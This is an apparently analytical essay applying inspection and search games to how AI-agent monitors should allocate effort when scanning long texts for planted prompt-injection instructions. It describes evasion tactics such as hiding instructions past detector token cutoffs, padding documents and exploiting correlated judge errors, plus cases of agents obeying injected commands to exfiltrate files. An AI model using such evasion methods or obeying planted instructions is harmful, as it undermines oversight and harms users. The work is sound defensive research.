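The nearest solved problem is how to set email filters against spear phishing, in which an attacker sends malicious email to carefully chosen people. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos studied how strict an organisation's filter should be for each employee in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (2015). The filter scores each email and blocks those above a threshold. The organisation sets a threshold for each employee. The attacker sees the thresholds and then picks a limited number of employees to target, since sending the same email to everyone would attract attention.

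For each employee u, the filter has a miss rate fᵤ, and Lᵤ is the expected damage if it lets targeted attacks through. Lᵤ combines how often attackers try, how likely the employee is to fall for the email, and how much harm would follow. The attacker targets the employees with the highest fᵤLᵤ. The organisation also loses when the filter blocks legitimate email or lets through ordinary spam, which goes to everyone regardless of the thresholds. For hidden instructions, employees correspond to segments and Lᵤ to vᵢ.

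Laszka and colleagues prove that the best thresholds give many employees the same value of fᵤLᵤ, with two kinds of exception. Compromising some employees would do so little damage that the attacker ignores them, so their filters need to deal only with spam. Others keep a higher value, and so remain more attractive to the attacker, because stricter filters would block too much of their legitimate email. A monitor might similarly accept a higher risk on a surface where false alarms are especially harmful.

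This model avoids a difficulty in the earlier example with two guards and four targets, where the defender's loss depended on how the attacker broke ties. Here the losses from spam and blocked email don't depend on whom the attacker targets, so the organisation loses the same amount whichever of several equally good options the attacker chooses.

To test the method, Laszka and colleagues trained simple filters on two public collections of email and invented an organisation with 31 employees, a few of whom could cause much more damage than the rest. They compared the personalised thresholds with two uniform ones, the best one if the attacker picks employees at random and the best one if the attacker picks those who could cause the most damage. The personalised thresholds led to lower losses in every comparison, however many employees the attacker targeted.

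The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used the same attacker that the thresholds were designed for, and a personalised policy can always set the same threshold for everyone. More usefully, the improvement was visible with realistic filters and did not shrink as the attacker targeted more people. The employees and their potential damages were invented, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real organisation would save.

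Separate organisations or users may each set their own thresholds. Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016) study this case in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* and find that when all users and the attacker choose simultaneously, there is always exactly one equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for the users as a group. If the result carries over to AI agents, operators could set thresholds for their own agents without a central authority.

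### False alarms in arms control

Inspectors of nuclear plants faced a similar problem decades earlier. To detect whether a plant's operator has secretly removed material, an inspector compares the amount that should be there with the amount measured. Measurements are never exact, so material can appear to be missing when nobody has taken any, and the inspector has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm.

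Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, choose a test for detecting theft in two steps. The first is a zero-sum game in which they fix the false alarm rate and find the test with the lowest miss rate against the operator's best way of hiding the theft. They then choose the false alarm rate in a second game, which is not zero-sum because a false alarm hurts both sides. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present the general theory, which extends ordinary statistical testing to data that someone may have manipulated.

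The two steps suit a text monitor well. It can first fix its total false alarm rate and find the thresholds that minimise the attacker's best chance of going undetected, then decide whether a higher or lower total would be better. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the method to inspections at several points in time. They combine the false alarm rates of the inspections with the same formula used for segments of a document, and look for the tests that minimise the worst-case miss rate for a given total false alarm rate.

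The plant operator can also choose to steal nothing, so deterrence is possible. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, had already considered an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy in advance. In the model Avenhaus describes, a state violates a treaty some of the time if the inspector makes no announcement. If the inspector credibly commits to a suitable false alarm rate, the state has nothing to gain by cheating and complies.

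Deterring an anonymous attacker this way would take a lot of false alarms. In the example with two positions, if an attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 1 when caught, the miss rate must be below 50% to make an attack unprofitable, and the two false alarm rates add up to at least 18%. If the attacker loses only 0.1 when caught, perhaps the price of a new account, the miss rate must be below 9% and the false alarm rates add up to at least 88%. False alarms also don't discourage an attacker who has no legitimate business with the agent, whereas a plant operator would like to avoid them.

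### Does the monitor still need to randomise?

The equalised thresholds are fixed, and an attacker who knows them gains no advantage from choosing one position over another. Whether the monitor should use a fixed rule like this or inspect at random, as in the previous two sections, depends on how much detection it gets for each extra unit of effort. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) summarises a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who watches two parties. The inspector should divide effort between them in fixed proportions if each extra unit increases detection by less than the one before, but should pick one party at random and concentrate on it if each unit adds more than the last.

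With bell-shaped scores, the first few false alarms allowed at each place increase detection the most, so the monitor should divide its allowance of false alarms between the places and doesn't need to choose among them at random. Dividing effort this way may not work for a careful inspection that requires reading the whole segment, because half an inspection may find nothing. A monitor can use fixed thresholds for a quick scan and still choose at random which segments to read closely.

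Random thresholds may help against attackers who can adjust the attack itself. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites research on email filtering and intrusion detection that found a randomised threshold can force an attacker to use a less effective attack.

### When the positions change

The main objection to position-dependent thresholds is that the differences between positions may not last. They vary between models, and an update to the agent or the detector could remove or reverse them. The high threshold at the edge would then be a weakness the operator had created.

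The table shows the attacker's best chance of success in the two-position example if the separations differ from those the operator measured. The compromise makes half the adjustment, so its thresholds differ by 0.5 instead of 1. The false alarm rates add up to 10% in every case.

| True separation, edge / middle | One threshold | Compromise | Equalised thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1, as measured | 74% | 67% | 63% |
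| 1.5 / 1.5 | 56% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 / 2 | 74% | 83% | 91% |

Full equalisation improves the result by 11 points if the measurements are right, but worsens it by 24 if the difference has disappeared. The compromise gives almost two-thirds of the gain and risks less than half of the loss. A single threshold for all positions is the safest choice when the operator has little evidence that the difference is real.

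The evidence that position within a text matters is weak. DeFuse detected instructions about equally well at every position, including the very beginning and end of a document, so a monitor using it would have no reason to adjust its thresholds for differences in detection. How often newer agents follow hidden instructions also varies more between surfaces than within them. Separate thresholds for each surface therefore seem more promising than separate thresholds for the front, middle and end of a text. *Stratified Variables Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2009) describes how nuclear inspectors similarly group material by properties such as purity, accessibility and available measurement methods before they plan their checks.

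An operator needs to know which surfaces the agent reliably reads before grouping them this way. Guo and colleagues ran each of their coding tasks three times without an attack and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. An operator could repeat this after each update.

Adjusting the threshold for position won't help much if the detector gives a new kind of attack a very low score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies failures where this happens and other software treats the low score as strong evidence that the text is safe. It also warns against testing a detector on hidden instructions by themselves, because in practice the detector has to find them inside a larger document. The miss rates used to set the thresholds should come from tests where the instructions are hidden in larger documents.

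An operator can easily keep false alarm rates up to date, because nearly all of the text a monitor reads is harmless. Measuring miss rates is harder, because the operator has to plant test instructions. The operator would need nearly 300 of them at each position to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 63% from one of 74%, and would have to repeat the test whenever the detector changed.

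## How much monitoring is worth buying as texts get longer?

A monitor that inspects ten segments of every document protects long documents much less than short ones. If every segment has the same follow rate v and detection rate d, the monitor inspects each of the n segments with probability k/n, and the attacker succeeds with probability

V = v(1 − dk/n).

Suppose v = 0.85 and d = 0.8, which are close to the values in the code change. With ten inspections, the attacker succeeds 51% of the time in a document of 20 segments and 82% of the time in a document of 200, compared with 85% without a monitor. To hold the attacker to 51%, the monitor has to inspect half of the text, however long it is.

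An attacker who can choose between documents will therefore prefer a long one, and an attacker who controls the whole document can pad it with harmless text. In tests by Phan and colleagues, padding did little to reduce how often undefended models followed hidden instructions, so the attacker loses almost nothing by adding it.

### Dividing attention between segments

The plans so far treat an inspection as all or nothing. Many monitors can also vary how hard they look, for example by reading a segment again or asking another model about it. Search theory has a standard way to describe this variation in effort. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory to a US Navy research group that looked for better ways to find submarines during the Second World War, and to the papers Bernard Koopman published afterwards.

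Let tᵢ now be the effort that the monitor spends on segment i. A common choice for the chance of catching an instruction there is

1 − exp(−aᵢtᵢ),

where aᵢ measures how quickly effort pays off in that segment. Each extra bit of effort catches the same share of whatever the monitor would still have missed. If one unit of effort catches 80% of instructions, two units catch 96% and half a unit catches 55%.

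An instruction in segment i then succeeds with probability vᵢ exp(−aᵢtᵢ). As before, the monitor brings this down to the same ceiling V wherever the follow rate is above V, and ignores the other segments. Solving for the effort gives

tᵢ = ln(vᵢ/V)/aᵢ.

If the monitor has a total effort of T to spend, V follows from

ln V = (Σ ln(vᵢ)/aᵢ − T) / Σ 1/aᵢ,

where the sums cover only the segments it searches.

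A little more monitoring effort in segment i lowers the attacker's overall chance of success at the rate pᵢaᵢvᵢ exp(−aᵢtᵢ), which equals pᵢaᵢV. The attacker has to make this rate the same in every searched segment, so pᵢ is proportional to 1/aᵢ. The follow rates do not appear in this proportion because the monitor's effort has already evened out the differences between them.

*Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria* (Nakai, 1988) solves the case where all the follow rates are equal. The hider's probabilities and the searcher's effort are then both proportional to 1/aᵢ, and the searcher fails with probability exp(−T/Σ(1/aᵢ)). As with thresholds, the searcher doesn't need to choose places at random, because returns diminish.

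Suppose one unit of effort catches 80% of instructions in any segment of the three-segment code change, and the monitor can divide one unit among the segments. It puts 13% of its effort into the front, 43% into the middle and 44% into the end, and the attacker hides instructions in each segment a third of the time. The attacker succeeds 43% of the time, compared with 52% when the monitor had to inspect one segment fully. The improvement comes from the assumption that half an inspection catches more than half as many instructions as a full one.

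In Koopman's original problem, the searcher had no opponent and divided effort to make detection as likely as possible, given beliefs about where the target was. Hong gives an example with two equally likely places, where effort detects targets twice as fast in one as in the other. With three units of effort, the best plan for those beliefs misses 17% of targets in the slow place and 9% in the fast one, or 13% on average. An attacker who knew the plan would always hide in the slow place. Dividing the effort two to one in favour of the slow place makes the miss rate 13.5% in both. This raises the average miss rate by less than one percentage point, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one place over the other.

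### The best amount to spend

With n equal segments and a total effort of B, the attacker succeeds with probability v exp(−aB/n). Let L be the expected harm from a document if every hidden instruction succeeded, and let c be the cost of one unit of effort. The operator wants to minimise the remaining harm plus the cost of monitoring:

Lv exp(−aB/n) + cB.

More effort is worthwhile as long as the next unit prevents more than c of harm. Setting the two equal gives (vaL/n) exp(−aB/n) = c, and therefore

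B = (n/a) ln(vaL/(cn)).

If n is larger than vaL/c, the logarithm is negative and the best amount is zero.

Suppose a successful instruction does $1,000 of damage and one document in 1,000 contains one, so L is $1 per document. Suppose also that a unit of effort costs a tenth of a cent and catches 80% of instructions in one segment, so a is about 1.61, and that v is 0.85.

| Segments | Effort per segment | Best spending (cents) | Attacker's success | Harm plus spending (cents) |
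|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 1% | 6.5 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 23.9 | 12% | 36.3 |
| 503 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 31% | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 62% | 81.6 |
| 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 85% | 85.0 |

The best level of spending rises at first because there are more places to search. But there is still only one instruction to find, so each unit of effort becomes less likely to find it. The first unit prevents almost 7 cents of expected harm in the shortest document, but slightly less than the tenth of a cent it costs in the longest. The best effort per segment falls steadily as documents get longer. Beyond 503 segments, it falls faster than the number of segments grows, so total spending declines.

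At the peak, monitoring costs vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss without a monitor, a familiar figure in computer security. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of functions relating spending to the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than this share of its expected loss, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. The University of Maryland's business school still presents 37% as a benchmark for executives (Maryland Smith, 2026). The limit depends on diminishing returns. It could be worth spending almost the full expected loss on a monitor that caught nothing until it had read the whole text, and then caught everything.

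The attacker succeeds most often in very long texts, where the best amount of monitoring falls to zero, but the operator has better options there than paying for a thin search. The last column of the table shows the least a document must be worth to the user before an agent should read it. For 1,000 segments, that is 82 cents. The operator can also lower L, for instance by preventing the agent from sending messages while it reads, or find a cheaper monitor. At a tenth of the price, monitoring would remain worthwhile up to about 13,700 segments instead of 1,370.

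The fall also depends on L staying the same as the text grows. This assumption is reasonable for a report by one author, but a page with 1,000 comments has more strangers writing on it than a page with 20. If the chance that a document contains an instruction grows in proportion to its length, L grows with n, the best effort per segment stays constant, and total effort keeps rising.

### Repeated looks make the same mistakes

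The recommended effort in the table for short documents is 2.6 units per segment. If a unit is one reading by a language model, this makes sense only if later readings can catch what earlier ones missed. The exponential formula assumes that the readings fail independently.

Research on language models as judges suggests that they don't. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model several times which of two answers was better, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. On one benchmark, the correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one, three and five votes gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, but this is limited evidence because a model that is wrong more than half the time shouldn't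 benefit from voting anyway. The results from all the juries together are better evidence, since predictions of their accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while a formula that included the correlation was off by less than 1.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. When a frontier model was paired with a smaller open model, the correlation was only 0.07.

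Suppose each of two looks misses 20% of hidden instructions, and their misses have correlation ρ. Both looks then miss an instruction with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If monitors' misses were as correlated as the judges' errors, the results would be:

| Who takes the second look | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| An independent monitor | 0 | 4% |
| A smaller open model after a frontier model | 0.07 | 5% |
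| A frontier model from another company | 0.56 | 13% |
| The same Qwen3 model again | 0.95 | 19% |

Reading everything twice with the same model would double the cost and barely change the miss rate. A different kind of monitor can be more useful for the second reading, even if it is weaker, as long as it doesn't miss most hidden instructions by itself.

Larger panels quickly stop adding information. The effective number of judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between them, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. By this measure, Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) puts the answer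 for binary errors at about two. The effective number describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it can't be used to predict how many instructions a panel would miss.

### A floor that more effort can't lower

Some mistakes are common to every judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences. Whether a text contains a planted instruction is usually clearer, so the share of instructions that every monitor misses could be smaller.

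Let β be that share. Andrey Garnaev's book *Search Games and Other Applications of Game Theory* (2000) includes a game of this type, in which unlimited effort still leaves the searcher with some chance of failure. For a text with equal segments, the attacker succeeds with probability

v[β + (1 − β) exp(−aB/n)],

which can never fall below vβ. If β is 5%, as in Kohli's experiment, and v is 0.85, the floor is 4.3%. In the 20-segment document, the best spending hardly changes, from 5.3 to 5.2 cents, but the attacker's success rises from 1.2% to 5.5%. An operator who assumed independence would buy almost the right amount of monitoring and expect far too much from it.

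For some kinds of attack, the floor may be much higher. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) compared injection detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless texts. One test set included instructions to do harmless tasks unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, a small classifier trained on data from the same benchmark, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%.

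*Confidently Wrong* found no sign that agents are more likely to ignore the instructions that detectors miss than the ones they catch. For two widely used detectors, attacks that got past the detector succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks that it caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. This supports multiplying the follow rate by the miss rate, as the formula for V does, at least for the attacks in that test.

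### When to read everything

Suppose again that an inspection is all or nothing and every segment is the same. Each inspection then lowers the expected harm by vdL/n, however many segments the monitor has already inspected. The monitor should read everything if an inspection costs less than this amount and nothing if it costs more. With v = 0.85, d = 0.8 and the costs in the earlier example, reading everything is best for documents of up to 680 segments.

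Inspecting a random half of the segments is never the cheapest plan when segments are equal and the operator can buy unlimited inspections. It is the best plan when something else limits the monitor, such as a waiting user or a shortage of processors. Partial inspection can also be cheapest when follow rates differ, because the monitor may stop once inspection has made the most dangerous segments no riskier than the others.

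Waiting time is often the tighter limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, report these typical times for checking one request:

| Type of detector | Time per request |
|---|---|
| Rules that look for keywords and patterns | under 1 millisecond |
| Small trained classifiers | about 10 milliseconds |
| Classifiers that use a larger model's internal activity | about 20 to 60 milliseconds |
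| GPT-4o as a judge | about 1.5 seconds |

At these speeds, checking 200 segments one after another would take two seconds with a small classifier and five minutes with the judge. Checking them in parallel shortens the wait but needs the same amount of computation. Most agents can therefore run a small classifier on the whole text, but not a large model.

Small classifiers can catch more injected texts than larger general-purpose judges. In Zhuowen Liu's tests at a 1% false alarm rate, a Horizon-Labs detector with 308 million parameters caught 82% of the injected texts from one agent benchmark and 100% from another. Two general-purpose judges from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78%. But the results depended on each detector's training data. PIGuard caught 95% of the instructions in the benchmark it had trained on and 2% of those in AgentDojo, while the Horizon-Labs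 detector caught 38% in the benchmark where PIGuard did best. The tests used only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts would do better.

An operator should also check that a detector processes the whole text. Most of the detectors in that comparison accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens and drop the rest, so an attacker could hide the instruction after the cutoff. Meta's Prompt Guard models avoid this by splitting a long text into 512-token segments and using the highest score. Like any full scan, this creates more chances for a false alarm.

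### Screening in two stages

A monitor can combine the two kinds of detector by scanning the whole text with the one that uses less compute, then checking whatever it flags with the more accurate one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which quickly rejected most of each picture and examined only the rest closely. It also describes later work in which a probe of a model's internal activity, followed by a language model, achieved most of the language model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe alone.

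*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives figures for an Anthropic system that guards against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, rather than against hidden instructions. A scan reads all traffic, and a careful check examines the exchanges it flags. The scan costs about a third as much per exchange as the careful check and accounts for about 77% of the total cost. These figures imply that about one exchange in ten reaches the careful check, and that the two together cost about 43% as much as checking everything carefully. The developers set the scan to flag the vast majority of known attacks and relied on the careful check to identify false alarms.

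For a long text, the gain from scanning before checking can be large. Suppose a text has 200 segments, and a careful check uses one unit of the monitoring budget per segment and catches 90% of the instructions in the segments checked. A scan uses a tenth of a unit per segment and flags 95% of instructions and 10% of harmless segments. Scanning the whole text uses 20 units, and checking the flagged segments uses about 20 more. With v = 0.85, the attacker succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 70% if the monitor used the same 40 units for careful checks of random segments.

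This comparison depends on how many instructions the scan catches, because an instruction it misses never reaches the careful check, however good that check is. Random checks cover 20% of the text here, so the scan is better only if it flags more than 20% of the instructions a capable attacker would use. With a limit of flagging 1% of harmless text, many of the detectors in Zhuowen Liu's comparison would have failed that test on instructions unrelated to the user's task. They would catch more if the limit were 10%.

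Some systems run the careful check only on cases where the scan is unsure. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows that widening this uncertain zone can add delay. For a detector of toxic text with a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sent texts scoring between 0.10 and 0.20 to the next stage. A margin of 0.15 sent all texts scoring from 0 to 0.30, which was most of the traffic, and raised the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds. On four of the other tasks, the choice of margin barely affected accuracy.

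A wider zone catches few of the confident mistakes studied in *Confidently Wrong*, because their scores are far from the threshold. Sending those cases to a larger model might not help, either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models grading work against written criteria gave the same wrong answer as a cheaper model in 86.5% of verdicts on its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. The paper suggests that the wording of the criteria may have clearly supported one answer while the official label gave another, in which case some of the "errors" came from the labels.

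The operator can reserve some careful checks for random segments that the scan didn't flag. In the 200-segment example, 20 extra checks would reduce the success rate from 85% to 77% for an instruction that the scan never flags. This protection is modest, but the checks also let the operator estimate what the scan misses, which can't be estimated from the flagged segments.

### SCOUT chooses detectors for each request

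A fixed scan has the same blind spots for every text. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced SCOUT, which chooses detectors for each request. They ran every detector on 400 sample texts and recorded its verdict and how long it took. When a new text arrives, the system works as follows:

1. It finds the ten samples that most resemble the new text in structure, ignoring the topic.
2. A small language model, based on Qwen3-4B, reads how each detector did on these samples and predicts whether it will be right this time, and how long it will take.
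3. The cheap detectors that it expects to be right run in parallel and vote, with more weight for those with better records.
4. If the vote is too close, a GPT-4o judge decides, unless the small model expects the judge to be wrong. The operator sets how close is too close.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts, many of them deliberately difficult:

| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Total time |
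|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges every text | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| SCOUT, recommended setting | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |
| SCOUT, faster setting | 10.6% | 20.5% | 87 s |
| SCOUT without the predictions | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| Majority vote of the cheap detectors | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |

At the recommended setting, the system missed about half as many attacks as GPT-4o and took 40% less time, while sending 256 of the 450 texts to the judge. It also flagged more than three times as many harmless texts as GPT-4o did. Its false-positive rate of 7.2% might be tolerable for one short message but would be far too high for each segment of a long document.

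The comparison without predictions suggests that much of the benefit comes from combining lightweight detectors with a judge, which any two-stage system can do. The predictions account for the drop from 9.0% to 6.3%, or about seven attacks. The recommended setting was also the one that performed best on the same texts, so the result may overstate how well it would work on others.

Tests on other benchmarks are more convincing because Zhang and colleagues kept the settings unchanged. SCOUT was faster than the judge in all six comparisons and missed fewer attacks in five. On one benchmark, it reduced missed attacks from 4.4% to 2.6% and false alarms from 16.8% to 3.2%, and took less than a fifth of the time. The exception was a test of conflicting instructions, where missed attacks rose from 0.8% to 13.8% while false alarms fell by about half.

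The time saved depends mainly on how often the judge can stay out of it. If p is the share of texts that reach the judge, the average time per text is

T = T_predict + (1 − p)T_cheap + pT_judge.

The predictions take about 25 milliseconds, so the system saves time as long as even a few percent of texts avoid the 1.5-second judge.

Missed attacks were almost always harmful in this study. When Zhang and colleagues passed the 16 attacks that SCOUT missed to a small agent with simulated tools, the agent carried out all of them. With no defence, it carried out 252 of the 255 attacks. A more resistant agent would have ignored many of them.

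SCOUT benefits from having detectors that make different mistakes. A classifier that needs little compute caught some attacks that the judge missed, so a varied set of detectors may avoid part of the correlation found among language-model judges. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. SCOUT chooses detectors by a fixed rule, and an attacker who could try many texts against it might find one that it sends to the wrong detector.

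## Where should a monitor look first, and can the agent's behaviour guide it?

The plans so far decide which segments a monitor reads before its budget runs out. Sometimes it has to keep reading until it finds the instruction, and then the order matters. Suppose an agent has just tried to send a company's files to a stranger. One of the hundreds of messages it read probably made it do this, and until someone finds that message, other agents may open it too. Without a warning sign like this, a good order helps less, because most texts contain no instruction and the monitor has to read all of a harmless text in any order.

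Search theorists call this problem box search. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces it to a 1963 report by Bram. A hider places a target in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens boxes one at a time until the target is found. Opening box i takes time tᵢ and reveals the target, if it is there, with probability dᵢ, so the searcher may have to open the same box more than once. The searcher tries to minimise the expected total time, and the hider tries to maximise it.

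### Blackwell's rule

Suppose the monitor knows the probability pᵢ that the instruction is in each segment. David Blackwell worked out the best order. The monitor should always turn next to the segment with the highest chance of a find per unit of time,

pᵢdᵢ/tᵢ,

and revise the probabilities after every failed inspection.

Suppose a long report takes three seconds to inspect and an email takes one. The instruction is in the report with probability 60% and in the email with probability 40%, and inspecting the right text catches it 80% of the time. Inspecting the report gives a 16% chance per second of finding the instruction (0.6 × 0.8/3), and inspecting the email gives 32%. The monitor should start with the email, even though the instruction is more likely to be in the report. If it finds nothing, the probability that the instruction is in the email drops to 12%, and the report becomes the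 better place to look.

Lidbetter gives a short proof, published by Black in 1965. Every search that is certain to succeed eventually includes the same looks, starting with a first look at every segment, then a second, and so on. Each look takes a fixed time and has a fixed chance of being the one that succeeds, so the searcher controls only the order and should put the most productive looks first. This order is always possible because a second look at a segment is never more productive than the first. The same argument applies to harm as well as time. If an undiscovered instruction does damage in proportion to the follow rate vᵢ, the monitor should rank segments by pᵢvᵢdᵢ/tᵢ.

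Blackwell's rule assumes that repeated looks at the same place fail independently. Language models tend to repeat their mistakes, so a monitor should move on sooner than the rule says, or use a different detector when it comes back.

### The hider's equalising strategy

A monitor facing an attacker doesn't know the probabilities, because the attacker chooses them. An obvious choice for the attacker is to make every segment equally attractive at the start of the search. This requires pᵢ to be proportional to tᵢ/dᵢ, which search theorists call the equalising strategy. The attacker is then more likely to use segments that take longer to read or where the detector is weaker. If the agent is equally obedient in all the inspected segments, the attacker in the fixed-budget game spreads instructions over them in the same proportions.

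The equalising strategy is optimal for the hider whenever the detection rate is the same everywhere. If all n segments also take one unit of time, the expected search time at equilibrium is

n/d − (n − 1)/2.

The formula comes from a search in which the monitor inspects all n segments and starts again if it misses the instruction. On average, (1 − d)/d rounds fail, each taking n inspections, and the successful round takes (n + 1)/2. With n = 100 segments and a detection rate of d = 0.8, the average is 25 + 50.5, or 75.5 inspections. A perfect detector would need an average of 50.5.

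The monitor needs very little randomness to achieve this. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) proved in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* that with equal segments, it can toss a coin once to choose between front to back and back to front, then read every round in that direction. Segment 3 of 100 is then read either third or ninety-eighth, for an average position of 50.5, which is the same for every segment.

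This method is dangerous if the search might be cut short. A monitor that stops after ten inspections will have read only the first ten or the last ten segments, so an attacker could safely hide an instruction anywhere in the middle 80. Starting at a random segment, reading to the end and continuing from the beginning gives the same expected search time. It also gives every segment a 10% chance of being read in the first ten inspections, so it is the better choice for an operator who isn't sure how long the monitor will have.

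Sometimes the monitor doesn't need randomness. Bui and colleagues point out that military commanders may find it hard to justify a random decision when lives are at stake, so they looked for fixed orders that work equally well. One was already known for the case where every look has a detection rate of exactly 0.5. The monitor reads from back to front in the first round and from front to back in every later round, and the hider gains nothing by knowing this. With two segments and a detection rate of 0.8 or more, no fixed order is optimal, because the first look succeeds so often that later rounds can't make up for the advantage of searching one segment first.

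### When detection differs between segments

With unequal detection rates, the equalising strategy is often best for the hider, but not always. Lidbetter considers two boxes that take equal time to search. Searching the box that holds the target finds it half the time if it is box 1 and 15 times out of 16 if it is box 2. The equalising strategy hides the target in box 1 with probability 65%.

Blackwell's rule then gives the searcher two basic cycles of five looks, one box 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and the other 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The expected search times are:

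| Cycle the searcher repeats | Target in box 1 | Target in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.07 | 1.33 |

Both cycles, and any mixture of them, take longer to find a target in box 1. A hider who noticed this would use box 1 more often, so the equalising strategy can't be part of an equilibrium. The optimal hider hides the target in box 1 with probability 79%. The searcher always begins there, and looks there twice before trying box 2 16% of the time.

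The mistake shortens the expected search time only slightly. Against the best possible search, the expected time is 2.46 with the equalising strategy and 2.49 with the optimal one. Numerical studies from the 1970s also found the equalising strategy to be a good approximation, according to *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023).

Suppose k misses in a row in one box are as likely as k + 1 in the other. Roberts and Gittins proved in 1978 that the equalising strategy is then optimal only for k up to 12, even though the two detection rates get closer together as k grows. No general formula is known for unequal rates, but Clarkson and Lin give an algorithm that progressively tightens upper and lower limits on the expected search time. The starting limits are easy to calculate. The expected time is at least the largest tᵢ/dᵢ and at most the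 sum of all of them, so for Lidbetter's two boxes it is between 2 and 3.07.

In box search, unlike in the fixed-budget game, the monitor can't leave out any segment, even one where the agent is unlikely to obey. If the instruction were in a segment the monitor had left out, the search would never end.

### Searching with a hint that might be wrong

A monitor may have a hint about where the instruction is. A user might remember which email looked odd, or a quick scan might have flagged part of a web page. The hint could be wrong, and an attacker may have tried to make it wrong. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) studies how far a searcher should trust such a hint when its reliability is unknown.

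A search that uses a hint can be judged by its consistency and its robustness. Consistency is the longest expected search time, over all possible hiding places, if the hint is right. Robustness is the longest expected search time whether or not the hint is right. Despite the names, lower is better for both.

Suppose a monitor is searching 100 equal segments for a hidden instruction, always detects it on reading the right segment, and has a hint that names ten segments. Without the hint, it would need 50.5 inspections on average. If it reads the ten named segments first and the hint is right, it needs an average of 5.5. If the hint is wrong, it needs an average of 55.5, made up of the ten named segments and 45.5 of the others. Fully trusting the hint therefore saves an average of 45 inspections when the hint is right and adds five when it is wrong.

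The monitor can also trust the hint only some of the time, reading the ten named segments first with probability α and last otherwise. With α = 0.8, it needs 23.5 inspections if the hint is right and 53.5 if it is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that no other search offers a better combination. For this example, consistency C and robustness R must satisfy

10C + 90R ≥ 5,050,

and the searches just described achieve equality. The proof imagines a hider who picks all 100 segments with equal probability. Every order of search takes the same time on average against this hider, so a searcher who gains in the named segments has to lose in the others.

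The choice is very different if the monitor has to stop after ten inspections:

| How the monitor uses the hint | Average inspections until found, hint right / wrong | Found within ten inspections, hint right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and reads in random order | 50.5 / 50.5 | 10% / 10% |
| Reads the named segments first 80% of the time | 23.5 / 53.5 | 80% / 2% |
| Always reads the named segments first | 5.5 / 55.5 | 100% / 0% |

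With a hard limit of ten inspections, the monitor cannot make up for a wrong hint. Spending eight inspections on randomly chosen named segments and two on the rest gives the same 80% chance of finding the instruction when the hint is right and 2% when it is wrong. Compared with spending all ten on the named segments, this loses 20 percentage points when the hint is right and gains only two when it is wrong.

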